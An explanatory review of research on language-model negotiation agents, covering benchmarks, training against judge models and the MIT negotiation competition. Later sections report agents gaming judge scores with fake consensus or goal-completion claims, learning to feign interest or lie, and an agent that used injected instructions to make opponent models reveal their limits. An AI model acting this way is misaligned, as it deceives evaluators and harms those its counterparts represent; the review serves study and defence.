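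Those results come from open models such as Llama 3.1 70B. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two possible moves but returned in games with three. Although these games involve no bargaining, the results suggest that models find it harder to choose a good reply as the number of options grows, and a contract with ten terms has far more options than either game.

### Communicate, predict, act

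Shoresh and colleagues scored prediction separately from performance in Communicate-Predict-Act, the arena of five games mentioned earlier. In each round, the players exchange private messages in pairs, then each privately predicts what every other player will do, and then they all act at once. A program compares the predictions with the moves, and the rules of the game determine the payoffs.

The games have two to five players:

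- In Coalition, players form a group and agree how to divide its earnings.
- In Scheduler, they must agree on one option but rank the options differently.
- In Tragedy of the Commons, they share a resource that runs out if they take too much.
- In Survivor, they form alliances and eliminate each other.
- In the last game, the winner is whoever picks the highest number that nobody else picked.

One bad partner in a cooperative game can spoil the result for everyone, so the researchers also compared models that had played separately in the same kind of game with identical partners. GPT-5 had the highest rating at 1603, and Mistral Small 3 had the lowest at 1420. The order varied between games. Qwen3-235B, for example, ranked second overall, first in Scheduler and fourth in Coalition. All eight models now have successors.

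Players' influence and transparency (being easy to predict) explained their success better than their skill at predicting others' moves. How deeply players planned also mattered little, and those who were easily influenced tended to do worse. The differences between models shrank considerably when the researchers removed communication, so the games seem to measure more than analytical skill.

This supports the view that understanding the opponent isn't enough, but it doesn't show that an opponent model is useless. In several of these games, players can agree on a plan before acting, and a player who keeps to the plan is easy to predict and a good partner. Being predictable may instead hurt a negotiator with a private limit, since an opponent who can predict its next concession has a reason to wait for it. Also, a language model assigned the planning scores by reading the reasoning, and a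 second judge gave exactly the same score in only 54% of cases across all the judged measures.

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also found a mismatch between reasoning and communication. It scored models' actions, reasoning and communication in 24 games. In the hardest group, which included games with hidden information, GPT-5 Pro averaged 92.0 for reasoning and 66.8 for communication. GPT-5.1 averaged 85.8 for reasoning and 83.7 for communication, and scored slightly higher than GPT-5 Pro for its actions (86.2 to 82.2). A language model scored the reasoning and communication here too, so small differences mean little.

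### SocialReasoning-Bench: value and care

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) scores a negotiating agent on how good a deal it gets for its user and how careful it is in getting it. In one setting, the agent arranges a meeting for a user who prefers some times to others. In the other, it buys a product for a user with a private maximum price. The opponent is always Gemini 3 Flash, which makes the first proposal, and the talks last up to ten rounds.

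The first score, outcome optimality, is the user's share of the surplus. In scheduling, it runs from 0 for the available time that suits the opponent best to 1 for the one that suits the user best. The second score, due diligence, is the share of the agent's decisions that match those of a simple program that checks the relevant information, opens with the user's best option, and concedes only after better options have failed.

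Microsoft Research counts 0.5 or more as high on each score, which gives four possible results.

| | Low diligence | High diligence |
|---|---|---|
| High value | Lucky | Robust |
| Low value | Negligent | Ineffective |

All four models completed nearly every task. In scheduling, more than half of each model's results were robust, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 90%. But in the marketplace, every model's average outcome was close to zero, meaning the user paid almost the maximum price. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash negotiated more carefully but were still ineffective in roughly 90% of them.

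Microsoft Research then added instructions to consult all available sources and push for the best possible outcome. This raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in the marketplace, but GPT-4.1 barely improved. The results date from May 2026, and newer models have come out since.

The marketplace scores may reflect the setup as much as the models' skill. The seller always opens above the buyer's maximum, so a buyer that bargains only until it can afford the product will score close to zero. GPT-5.4 captured more than 38% of the surplus against the program in TERMS-Bench. The high diligence scores show that following sensible steps isn't enough to get a good price. Because neither side knows the other's preferences at the start, a poor result could come from misreading the opponent, bargaining badly, or both. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) adapts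 both settings to train small models, which is one possible remedy.

### Full disclosure with newer models

The Salesforce study used models from 2025. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, run in November with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Each model mostly played copies of itself. Under coarse disclosure, agents learned a limited fact about the others, such as which resource they preferred, while full disclosure gave them the others' exact values.

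In one of the three settings, two agents exchange resources. Suppose A has two units of X and values each X at 30 and each Y at 70. B has two units of Y and values each Y at 20 and each X at 80. If they swap everything, A gains 140 − 60 = 80 and B gains 160 − 40 = 120, for a joint value of 200. A could instead offer one X for two Y. A then gains 140 − 30 = 110, B gains 80 − 40 = 40, and the joint value falls to 150. An agent that knows B's exact values can see that B would still profit from this offer.

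Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the agent's own gain but lowers the joint value compared with the previous offer. In the markets where B had more opportunity to make such counteroffers, full disclosure raised GPT-6 Sol's average number of extractive counteroffers per negotiation from 0.63 to 1.50. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum joint value, while A's fell by 22.5%. Unlike the sellers in the car sale, these agents used what they knew for their own benefit.

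Across all the two-resource markets, full disclosure lowered GPT-6 Sol's joint value from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%, because better information helped that model find good trades. With ten resources, good trades are harder to find, and full disclosure raised joint value for nine of the ten models but hardly changed GPT-6 Sol's.

The clearest losses came in an auction with three buyers and three sellers, where everyone submits one price at the same time. The highest bidder is paired with the lowest-priced seller, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, and a pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and a seller's cost is 30. If each knows the other's number, the buyer may bid 40 and the seller may ask 70. They then don't trade, and they lose a possible gain of 50.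 The next table shows how much of the available gain the agents achieved.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Full disclosure lowered the total gain for nine of the ten models. Nearly all of the loss came from incompatible prices, because the auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. Agents in a conversation could have revised their prices, so the auction results probably overstate the harm disclosure would do in a negotiation.

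In the third setting, a buyer and a seller negotiate one price in up to six messages, and the last message can only be an acceptance or a rejection. Erdogan and colleagues score the balance of the deal, with 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal. Full disclosure lowered Grok 4.7's score from 0.71 to 0.17, although its agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%. Grok sellers captured 98.7% of the surplus when they spoke first and 17.4% when they spoke second.

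This result is unfair, but it is strong for a self-interested bargainer. The player who speaks first makes the final offer, in message five. The other player can then only accept or get nothing, so a selfish first player who knows the other's limit should demand nearly everything. GPT-5.1 also seems to have used the deadline. With full disclosure, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations reached a final offer, and in 13 of those it asked for more than in its previous offer. With coarse disclosure, five reached that stage, and it raised its demand in two.

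The researchers also gave exact information to only one side. In the auction, the informed side's share of the gain rose for all four models tested. In two-message bargaining, with all ten models, an informed seller that made the only offer did better than under coarse disclosure. When the buyer made the only offer, the information did not help the seller with nine of the ten models.

### Helpfulness, planning or prompts

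Judging by the newer models' results, language models probably can use information against an opponent. But nobody has tested these models in a ten-term negotiation where one side is told the other's priorities. The difference from the Salesforce study could therefore come from the models, the simpler decisions, or the instructions.

Training models to be helpful could make them too accommodating. The sellers in the car sale fit this explanation, and so does an earlier Microsoft marketplace simulation, where agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time. But Qwen played both buyer and seller, and a general habit of pleasing others would have affected both roles, yet its buyers held back what the seller wanted.

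The habit may also depend on the developer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between models. In self-play, buyers captured on average 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller against models from other developers. This may explain part of the buyer's advantage in the Salesforce study, but not all of it, since DeepSeek-R1 buyers had a similar lead.

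Weak planning over several turns explains more of the car-sale results. The agents could write a sensible trade but didn't build on it in the next offer, and sellers gave up options without getting a better price. The newer models exploited their information in settings with one price or two resources, where there is less to plan. However, planning had low importance in Communicate-Predict-Act, at least as measured by a judge model, which counts against this explanation.

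The prompts differed too. The agents in the car sale were told to pursue their own preferences, but also that "Making a deal is important!" From turn 16 they had to converge towards a deal, and from turn 31 they had to accept any offer better than no deal. No deal was worth the same as the worst possible contract, so this covered nearly every offer. These instructions don't explain why buyers did better than sellers, since both sides had them, but they could have stopped an informed seller from holding out for a higher price.

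Erdogan and colleagues instead instructed each agent to maximise its own payoff, and their bargaining prompt ruled out any reward for fairness or agreement. The resource-trading prompt also told agents to compare possible trades and not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable. When the researchers had a third copy of the model propose trades that would maximise joint value, full disclosure produced nearly the best possible result for the four models they tested. The harm from disclosure therefore depends on the agents' goal.

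Liang and Xu's prompts told the agents how patient each side was, as a number for how much of a deal's value that side would keep after each round of delay. Of the variation in the split that the experimental settings explained, 90% came from differences in this number. An evaluator who runs the car sale with only one prompt therefore can't tell how much of an informed seller's failure comes from the model and how much from the prompt. A better test would run both the Salesforce prompts and the own-payoff prompts on older and newer models, keeping the ten terms and the lists the same.

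## Training agents in the testbed

A developer can try to improve an agent's bargaining by changing its prompt or by training the model. A negotiation test already provides most of what training requires, because it generates episodes and scores them. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce the messages in good episodes, whoever wrote them. In reinforcement learning, the model plays the episodes itself, and its messages become more likely if the result was better than usual and less likely if it was worse.

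### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks in both ways. In the task, two players divide five to seven items of three types. Each player privately values the whole pool at 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

The researchers first trained an agent to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too easily. They then had it negotiate with a copy of itself, and after each conversation they rewarded every word it had used:

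reward for a word = 0.95^(number of words still to come) × (score − average score so far).

If the average is 5.5 and the agent scores 8, the last word earns 2.5 and a word 20 places earlier earns 0.36 × 2.5 = 0.9.

When the researchers updated both copies, the agents drifted away from human language. The score does not reward ordinary English, so two agents that change together can settle on wording that works only between them. The researchers therefore kept the opponent fixed and added a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

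The next table shows average scores, with failed talks counted as zero. "Looking ahead" means the agent simulates several continuations before choosing a message.

| Agent | Score against the imitation agent | Score against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation, looking ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
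| Reinforcement learning, looking ahead | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score by 1.7 points against the opponent it trained with but lowered it by 0.4 points against people. The training opponent gave in easily, and the agent reached fewer deals with people than the imitation agent did. Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that the trained agent outperformed the imitation agent with people holds for completed deals (6.4 points versus 6.2) but not for the average over all negotiations.

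They also found cases where an agent feigned interest in something worthless to it. For example, an agent that doesn't value hats might demand them, then give them up in return for a book. The paper gives examples of this but doesn't report how often it happened.

### Learning from the judge's favourite episodes

*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) brought this kind of training to SOTOPIA, where a judge model provides the score. The researchers had GPT-4 write 100 new scenarios for each round of training, none of which appear in the test. Two copies of GPT-4 played ten pairs of characters in each scenario, and GPT-4 rated how well each character achieved its goal. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to imitate the best-rated episodes. Next, the trained model played against itself, and GPT-4 rated those episodes too. The researchers then trained the model on the top fifth.

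They tested each version against GPT-3.5. Human annotators and GPT-4 scored goal completion in the same 28 episodes from the hard set, and the annotators didn't know which character was the trained agent.

| Agent | GPT-4's score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own best episodes only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained to imitate GPT-4 only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
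| Imitation, then its own best episodes | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The full training raised the small model's score by 2.46 points when GPT-4 was the rater and by 1.40 points when people were. It closed 93% of the gap between the small model's performance and GPT-4's by GPT-4's ratings, but 59% by human ratings.

### Why the judge's scores rose faster

Suppose half of an agent's episodes make real progress worth 4 points and the other half make progress worth 5. Half of the episodes in each group also end with a cheerful statement that everyone got what they wanted, and the judge wrongly adds 2 points for this. The judge's scores are then 4, 5, 6 and 7 in equal numbers, and average 5.5.

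If the developer keeps the top half, only the episodes scored 6 and 7 remain. All of them contain the cheerful statement, but their real progress still averages 4.5. An agent that learns to imitate them will average 6.5 from the judge without having improved. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A model can learn to exploit the judge's errors only if they are consistent. Random errors may get poor episodes selected, but they give the model no pattern to learn. In *SOTOPIA-π*, the selected episodes evidently taught some real skill, since scores from human raters also rose. But GPT-4 both selected the training episodes and scored the test, so any habit it overrated in training also earned extra points in the test. The original validation of GPT-4 as a judge does little to rule out this problem, because it used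 models that had not been trained on GPT-4's ratings.

The correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores also fell, from 0.76 for the untrained model to 0.58 for the fully trained one. With only 28 episodes per model, this drop could be due to chance. Even the 1.40-point gain in human scores is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The exact size of the inflation is therefore uncertain, although the gap between GPT-4's scores and human scores was larger for every trained version than for the untrained model.

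The opponent's results are also worrying for negotiation. Human annotators gave GPT-3.5 a goal score of 2.98 against the untrained model, 3.64 against GPT-4, and 5.55 against the fully trained model, which itself scored only 4.29. The trained model thus left its opponent better off than GPT-4 did and got less for itself. The researchers attribute this to the two sides more often reaching agreements that satisfied both. Their selection rule may have encouraged such agreements, because outside the top two episodes for each character, they kept an episode only if both characters' scores passed a threshold.

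### Rewarding single messages

*Sotopia-RL* rewards each message separately rather than the episode as a whole. If a buyer opens well and then concedes everything, a single low rating for the episode discourages the good opening too. *Sotopia-RL* also combines several ratings in a weighted sum, so a message can earn credit for building the relationship or gaining knowledge as well as for advancing the goal. With weights of 0.5 for the goal and 0.25 for each of the other two, a message rated 8 for the goal, 4 for the relationship and 2 for knowledge would earn 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5.

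The researchers found that both features were critical for stable and effective training. Using several ratings may also make it harder to score well with a single trick. But no program can check whether a message was good for a relationship, so the rewards still depend on judgement. The weights are also as arbitrary as those in SOTOPIA's plain average.

### Choosing how long to think

The small Llama model that outscored the leading models of 2025 in self-play was trained to vary how much it reasons. Wang and colleagues defined four modes of reasoning, which range from answering immediately to drafting several strategies and simulating the effects of each. The model first imitated examples written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, and then practised on single turns taken from many conversations.

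For each turn, the agent wrote 16 replies, and a judge rated progress towards the goal before and after each one. The reward depended on how much of the remaining distance the reply covered. A reply that raises the rating from 6 to 8 covers half the distance to 10, while one that raises it from 2 to 4 covers a quarter. When all the replies earned the same reward, training favoured the shorter modes. The trained agent used the most elaborate mode in 53% of turns 1 to 4 and answered immediately in half of turns 14 to 20.

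In early experiments, the agent also learned to write longer replies without improving its strategy. The researchers added a length factor that halves the reward at 250 tokens and reduces it to zero at 325. Without the factor, the Qwen version used 1,617 tokens per turn instead of 647 and scored lower on the hard set (7.56 versus 7.85).

Imitation produced most of the Llama agent's gain against GPT-4o on the hard set, raising its goal score from 6.21 to 7.14. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 7.68.

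Wang and colleagues took more precautions against an inflated score than *SOTOPIA-π* did. They used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge in training and GPT-4o in the test, and they tested the agent on new scenarios. They also used two more judges to compare the agent with one trained by a standard method. Both gave the new agent higher scores, but its hard-set score was 7.31 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 8.58 with Llama 3.1 70B. Neither of these judges scored the untrained model, so their scores don't show how much of the total gain depends on the choice of judge.

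Human annotators also preferred the agent to three other trained agents in blind comparisons. They checked for a list of tricks that had appeared during the experiments, such as writing "##100% GOAL completion##" or announcing a consensus before any discussion. They found none, though this check could have missed subtler tricks.

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from NegotiationArena, where the rules determine the payoff. Without further training, the Qwen agent's average payoff from splitting $100 with GPT-4o rose from $14.23 to $35.71. The two sides' combined payoff rose from $32.68 to $79.23, which implies a deal in about 79% of games instead of 33%. The agent had learned to reach agreement much more often, but its share of the combined payoff hardly changed (44% to 45%).

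### A score fitted to human preferences

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tried to build human judgement into the score. Their test, AgoraBench, puts a buying agent in nine market conditions, including a monopoly, payment by instalments and a seller with a bad reputation. They showed 180 people pairs of negotiations and asked which was better, then fitted a formula to the answers:

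MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × item match.

The price reduction is the drop from the seller's opening price, divided by the difference between that price and the seller's cost. The item match measures how similar the purchase is to what the buyer wanted. The formula predicted people's choices with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone and 0.5 for guessing.

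In the car sale, the seller's limit is 3,000 and the buyer's is 4,000. If the seller opens at 5,000 and they settle at 3,500, the buyer gets half the surplus, a price reduction of 0.75 and the right car, so its MERIT score is about 2.27 out of 3. If the seller had opened at 7,000, the same price would have given the buyer a score of 2.38, although the buyer is no better off. A buyer that pays its full limit of 4,000 after an opening of 5,000 still scores 1.55. The formula therefore gives an agent a strong reason to buy the right item even at a poor price.

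Oh and colleagues used MERIT in prompts to guide agents. GPT-5.1's average score for single products rose from 1.85 to 2.03 against a DeepSeek seller. The guided agents began to estimate the seller's cost and calculate what a given price would be worth. However, Oh and colleagues then scored the agents with the same formula that had guided them.

The researchers also trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on the negotiations that people had preferred. The training episodes came from one market condition and from GPT and Gemini models, while the test covered all nine conditions and used a DeepSeek seller that the model had not seen in training. With a single product, the score barely changed, from 1.325 to 1.332. With several products, it rose from 0.986 to 1.459 as the deal rate rose from 65.3% to 93.1%. Assuming failed talks score zero, the average score per completed deal rose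 only from 1.51 to 1.57, so nearly all the improvement came from closing more deals. The results date from February 2026, and most of the models now have successors.

### Training with computed payoffs

A judge isn't needed when a program can calculate the surplus. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* trains two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to negotiate prices. The models first imitated DeepSeek-R1 playing itself, then practised against GPT-4.1. The paper tests them against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which neither stage of training had used.

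| Measure | Test opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's surplus share | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's surplus share | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller's losing deals when no deal was possible | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
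| 8B seller's losing deals when no deal was possible | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation carried over well to new opponents, including GPT-4.1, which was still new to the models at that stage. It helped most with cheap products, where there is little surplus to divide. In the cheapest fifth of products, the 8B buyer's share of the surplus against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%.

Taking a larger share of the surplus in each deal didn't always raise the seller's income, because it sometimes closed fewer deals. Before training, the 14B seller closed deals in 97.3% of its talks with GPT-4.1 and took 39.4% of the surplus in those deals, or 38% across all talks. After imitation, it took at most about 68% per deal but closed deals in only half its talks, so its overall share was no more than 34%. Reinforcement learning raised the overall share to about 40%.

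The researchers blame the reward for undoing the gains from imitation:

reward = 0.5 × readable commands + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share.

Walking away always earns zero for surplus, while a deal may earn something, so they argue that training favours closing deals. A losing deal also earns the same for surplus as a sensible refusal. For example, a seller with a limit of 3,000 earns zero whether it accepts 2,900 or refuses.

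This explains the losing deals better than it explains the lower surplus share. TERMS-Bench also counts failed talks as zero when it calculates surplus efficiency, and doing so needn't reward weak bargaining. After imitation, the 8B buyer closed about 70% of its talks with GPT-4.1 and took 40.8% of the surplus in those deals, or 28% across all talks. Reinforcement learning was supposed to raise this payoff, but the buyer's share of the surplus fell to 20.4%, so it would have earned less than before even if it had closed every deal.

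The consistency term may be partly responsible. It deducts 0.25 if the agent accepts an offer worse than one it rejected earlier, and another 0.25 if it makes an offer worse than one the opponent has already rejected. An agent that accepts the first offer can't break either rule. If that offer gives it 20% of the surplus, its reward is 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. If it holds out for 40% but breaks one rule, its reward is 1.25 + 0.4 = 1.65. Computing the payoff avoids a judge's mistakes, but an agent can still learn the wrong behavior from the other reward terms.

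### Does training for surplus teach deception?

The feigned interest in the 2017 experiment shows how training for reward could teach an agent to deceive. Most people in the training data were honest, so an agent that imitates them is unlikely to lie. Once the reward depends only on points, lies that lead to better deals become more likely. The training opponent was also fixed and had no memory, so it could never learn to disbelieve the agent.

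AgoraBench provides weaker evidence that lying helps negotiators. Oh and colleagues report that letting the parties mislead each other raised buyers' scores by 0.10 on average and the deal rate by about 11 percentage points. But their average for deceptive markets includes negotiations over several products, while the honest market has only one. When both markets had a single product, the five models' average score was 1.20 in the honest market and 1.27 in the deceptive one, and their deal rate was about 78% in both. Most of the reported effect may therefore come from having more products to choose from. The small link between lying and surplus share in PieArena is also inconclusive.

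Some evidence also goes against the idea. The models trained on bilateral trade did not push their opponents into more losing deals, and such deals stayed close to zero throughout. Counting losing deals would detect only extreme manipulation, though, since a lie that moves the price within the ZOPA leaves both sides with a gain. *SOTOPIA-π* also examined conversations in which each character had to reveal a secret without admitting it was their own. GPT-4 attributed the secret to a friend or a story it had heard. The model trained to imitate GPT-4 usually avoided the subject, and when it did reveal the secret, it failed to hide whose it was. However, that model's training had rewarded goal ratings rather than surplus.

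Counting lies before and after training, using a measure like PieArena's lie rate, would provide much better evidence than any of these results.

Training with a judge can also reward false statements aimed at the judge. One trick that Wang and colleagues listed is a closing summary that describes an agreement the two sides never made. The opponent is unlikely to believe this, having taken part in the conversation, but a judge model might. When the payoff is computed instead, a false summary doesn't increase it, though a lie that changes the opponent's offer still can.

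## Winning by exploiting the opponent or the rules

An agent can score highly without any training if whoever writes its instructions finds a weakness in the opponents or the rules. In a competition that MIT researchers ran in February 2025, one of the most profitable agents did this by tricking its opponents into revealing their positions.

### The MIT competition

Participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so differences between them came from the instructions or from chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely on the participant's advice.

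Participants practised on the sale of a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table, a scenario the participants hadn't seen. Participants then received their results and revised their instructions, and 197 agents entered the final round. This had three scenarios: the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, which gives

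254 × 253 + 3 × (197 × 196) = 180,098 negotiations.

An early version of the paper reported about 120,000, roughly the size of the final round alone.

In the chair sale, the seller could sell the chair to a shop for $40, and the buyer could buy a similar one there for $120. The two sides had $80 to divide, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. In the two contract negotiations, each side could earn up to 3,500 points with a deal and got 500 without one. The organisers judged agents on the value they claimed, the joint value they created, how their opponents rated the experience, and how few messages they needed.

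### Warm and dominant agents

GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the instructions, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The next table shows the average change in an agent's result with 50 more points of warmth or dominance, calculated from the published regressions.

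| Scenario | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Chair | +$3 | no clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | no clear effect | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, although they tended to get less from each one. In the employment contract, the average deal was worth about 2,140 points to each side, about 1,640 more than they got without a deal. An agent that gives up 33 points per deal more than makes up for it by closing two extra deals in every hundred negotiations. Warmth had no significant effect on the joint value of completed deals, so warm agents weren't better at finding good trades.

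Some of the lower earnings per deal may be a selection effect. If warm agents reach agreement in difficult negotiations where others would have failed, those deals may be less profitable and lower the average.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the final paper in the journal PNAS, contrasts two agents. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless means, and its opponents often walked away. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get the best possible terms. It scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, and it did well at closing deals and claiming value.

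These results are correlations, since nobody assigned warmth at random. Warm instructions may also have been more carefully written. One entry that scored zero on both scales consisted only of an order to be the worst negotiator possible. A few entries like this could make coldness look more harmful than it is.

The choice of model probably matters more. About a third of the final-round negotiations failed, even though a deal on the chair could always have benefited both sides. GPT-4o mini was also unusually bad at closing deals in TERMS-Bench. With a model that rarely walks away from a good deal, warmth would prevent few failures, and what it loses on each deal could outweigh that benefit. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, also cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side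 treats it.

Participants didn't move towards warmth. After seeing their preliminary results, they made their agents less warm and more dominant on average.

### Injected instructions

A language model receives its user's instructions and its opponent's messages as text, and it can confuse the two. An injected instruction exploits this by getting the model to treat part of an opponent's message as a command to follow.

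An agent called "Inject+Voss" used an injected instruction to make opponents reveal the terms they would accept. In one published chair sale, the buyer disclosed that it would pay up to $120. The agent sold at that price and captured the whole surplus.

Taivo Pungas, who wrote the agent's instructions and works for the negotiation software company Pactum, reports winning the prize for most value claimed (Pungas, in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*). But the July 2025 version of the study ranks the agent second on value claimed. It also ranks the agent in the bottom 12% for opponents' ratings of the experience, which kept it from winning overall.

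The outcome therefore depended on the weights. Suppose the organisers had ranked agents by a weighted average of two percentiles, one for value claimed and one for opponents' ratings. An agent in the 99th percentile for value claimed and the 12th for ratings would rank below one in the 80th for both, unless value claimed had a weight above 78%. If only value claimed had counted, Inject+Voss would have finished at or near the top.

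The opponents' ratings are also a doubtful measure of their reaction to the trick. The opponents were copies of GPT-4o mini, which rated almost every completed deal about the same. In the chair sale, completed deals averaged about 5.7 with very little variation, while failed talks averaged about 3.4. A low average rating therefore mostly reflects failed talks. Failed talks also reduce the value claimed, so the overall ranking penalised them twice.

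Some evidence suggests that the ratings resemble human ones. A model read 228 transcripts of negotiations involving people and predicted how each person would rate the experience. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the actual ratings.

In earlier work on a simulated marketplace, Microsoft found that GPT-4o and two small open models were also significantly vulnerable to injected instructions, and contrasted them with frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent's success in 2025 may therefore be weak evidence of how it would do against current leading models.

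One fix is to screen messages for injected instructions before the opponent reads them, but a strict filter might also block normal bargaining, such as asking an opponent for its best offer. Pungas instead recommends a hybrid system, in which a language model handles the conversation and ordinary software does the arithmetic and checks each agreement against fixed limits. These checks would prevent deals worse than the agent's BATNA, but the agent could still disclose its limit and end up with a deal exactly at it. Hiding the limit from the language model could prevent that too, but it would make it harder for the model to plan its concessions. The test would also then measure the whole system, so it would reveal less about the model's own judgement.

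### The overall winner

The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation. Its instructions required it to rank its objectives, work out how much each term mattered, set a limit, consider what the opponent might want and plan its concessions before negotiating, and to hide this analysis from the opponent. In the multi-issue negotiations, it earned the most points, ranked third for joint value and received the second-best ratings from opponents.

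In one negotiation, NegoMate sold a chair for $100 to a buyer who had opened at $80, capturing $60 of the $80 surplus.

The researchers see this as evidence for the standard advice to prepare thoroughly. But GPT-4o mini doesn't reason at length before replying unless instructed to, so NegoMate's instructions may have helped mainly by making a small model think more than its opponents did. Many newer models reason by default, so the same instructions would probably help them less. PieArena's results fit this explanation, since added planning helped weaker models most.

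### Learning a fixed simulator

If the opponent always follows the same rules, as in TERMS-Bench, a developer can improve an agent's score by learning those rules. Knowing them helps only against opponents that behave the same way.

The investment firm Paradigm runs a public contest that participants could win by exploiting the opponent or the rules. Participants write instructions for an agent that divides books, hats and balls with a baseline agent over ten games. The baseline doesn't change, and participants can try again as often as they like. The leader averaged 93.4% after 61 attempts, and the participant in third place averaged 91.3% after six.

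The leaderboard doesn't show whether the best instructions contain good general advice or exploit habits of the baseline. Luck may also affect the scores. Suppose results vary by 15 points from game to game, so a ten-game average has a standard error of about 4.7 points. If someone submits equally good instructions 61 times and the leaderboard keeps the best result, that result will be about 11 points too high on average, compared with about 6 points for six attempts. The fourth- and fifth-placed participants had almost the same score after 35 and five attempts respectively, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the whole ranking.

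The usual fix is to let developers practise against one set of opponents and test the finished agents once against another. The test opponents should follow different rules, since new random draws from the same formulas would preserve the pattern that agents can exploit. However, outsiders can't repeat the test while the opponents are secret, and developers can start learning the rules once the opponents are public. If the organisers replace the opponents every year, a higher score may only mean that the new ones are easier.

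The MIT competition changed the scenario between practice and testing, but the opponents in both ran on GPT-4o mini. A participant who discovered a weakness in the model while selling a lamp could therefore still exploit it in a rental negotiation.

### Claims that nobody can check

In a one-off negotiation, an agent can invent a rival offer, a strict budget or a deadline without penalty. In the earlier car sale, the buyer would pay up to 4,000 and the seller would accept 3,000. An honest buyer who settles at 3,500 gains 500. If the buyer instead invents a rival offer of 3,200 and the seller matches it, the buyer gains 800.

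Microsoft found that even very strange claims can work in a simulated coffee-bean market. It generated bargaining tactics from unrelated topics, such as poker or crocodile tears, and describes these topics as quite effective sources of tactics. In one tactic, the buyer says a random number generator set its price and that it can't override the result. An agent using such a tactic may get a good price because the opponent has no sensible way to respond to nonsense.

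But deception can also drive opponents away. The agent called The Art of the Deal was explicitly instructed to lie about deadlines and invent competition, and it struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations failed. In PieArena, lying was linked to only a slightly larger share of the gain, in an analysis that excluded failed negotiations.

A designer can let the seller ask for proof. If the seller checks the rival offer with probability q and leaves when it finds a lie, the dishonest buyer's expected gain is

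800 × (1 − q).

Once q exceeds 37.5%, this is less than the 500 the buyer would gain honestly. The drawback is that the designer's choice of how often checks happen and what they reveal largely determines whether lying is profitable. Repeated negotiations are another option, since a caught liar loses future deals, but they take many more episodes.

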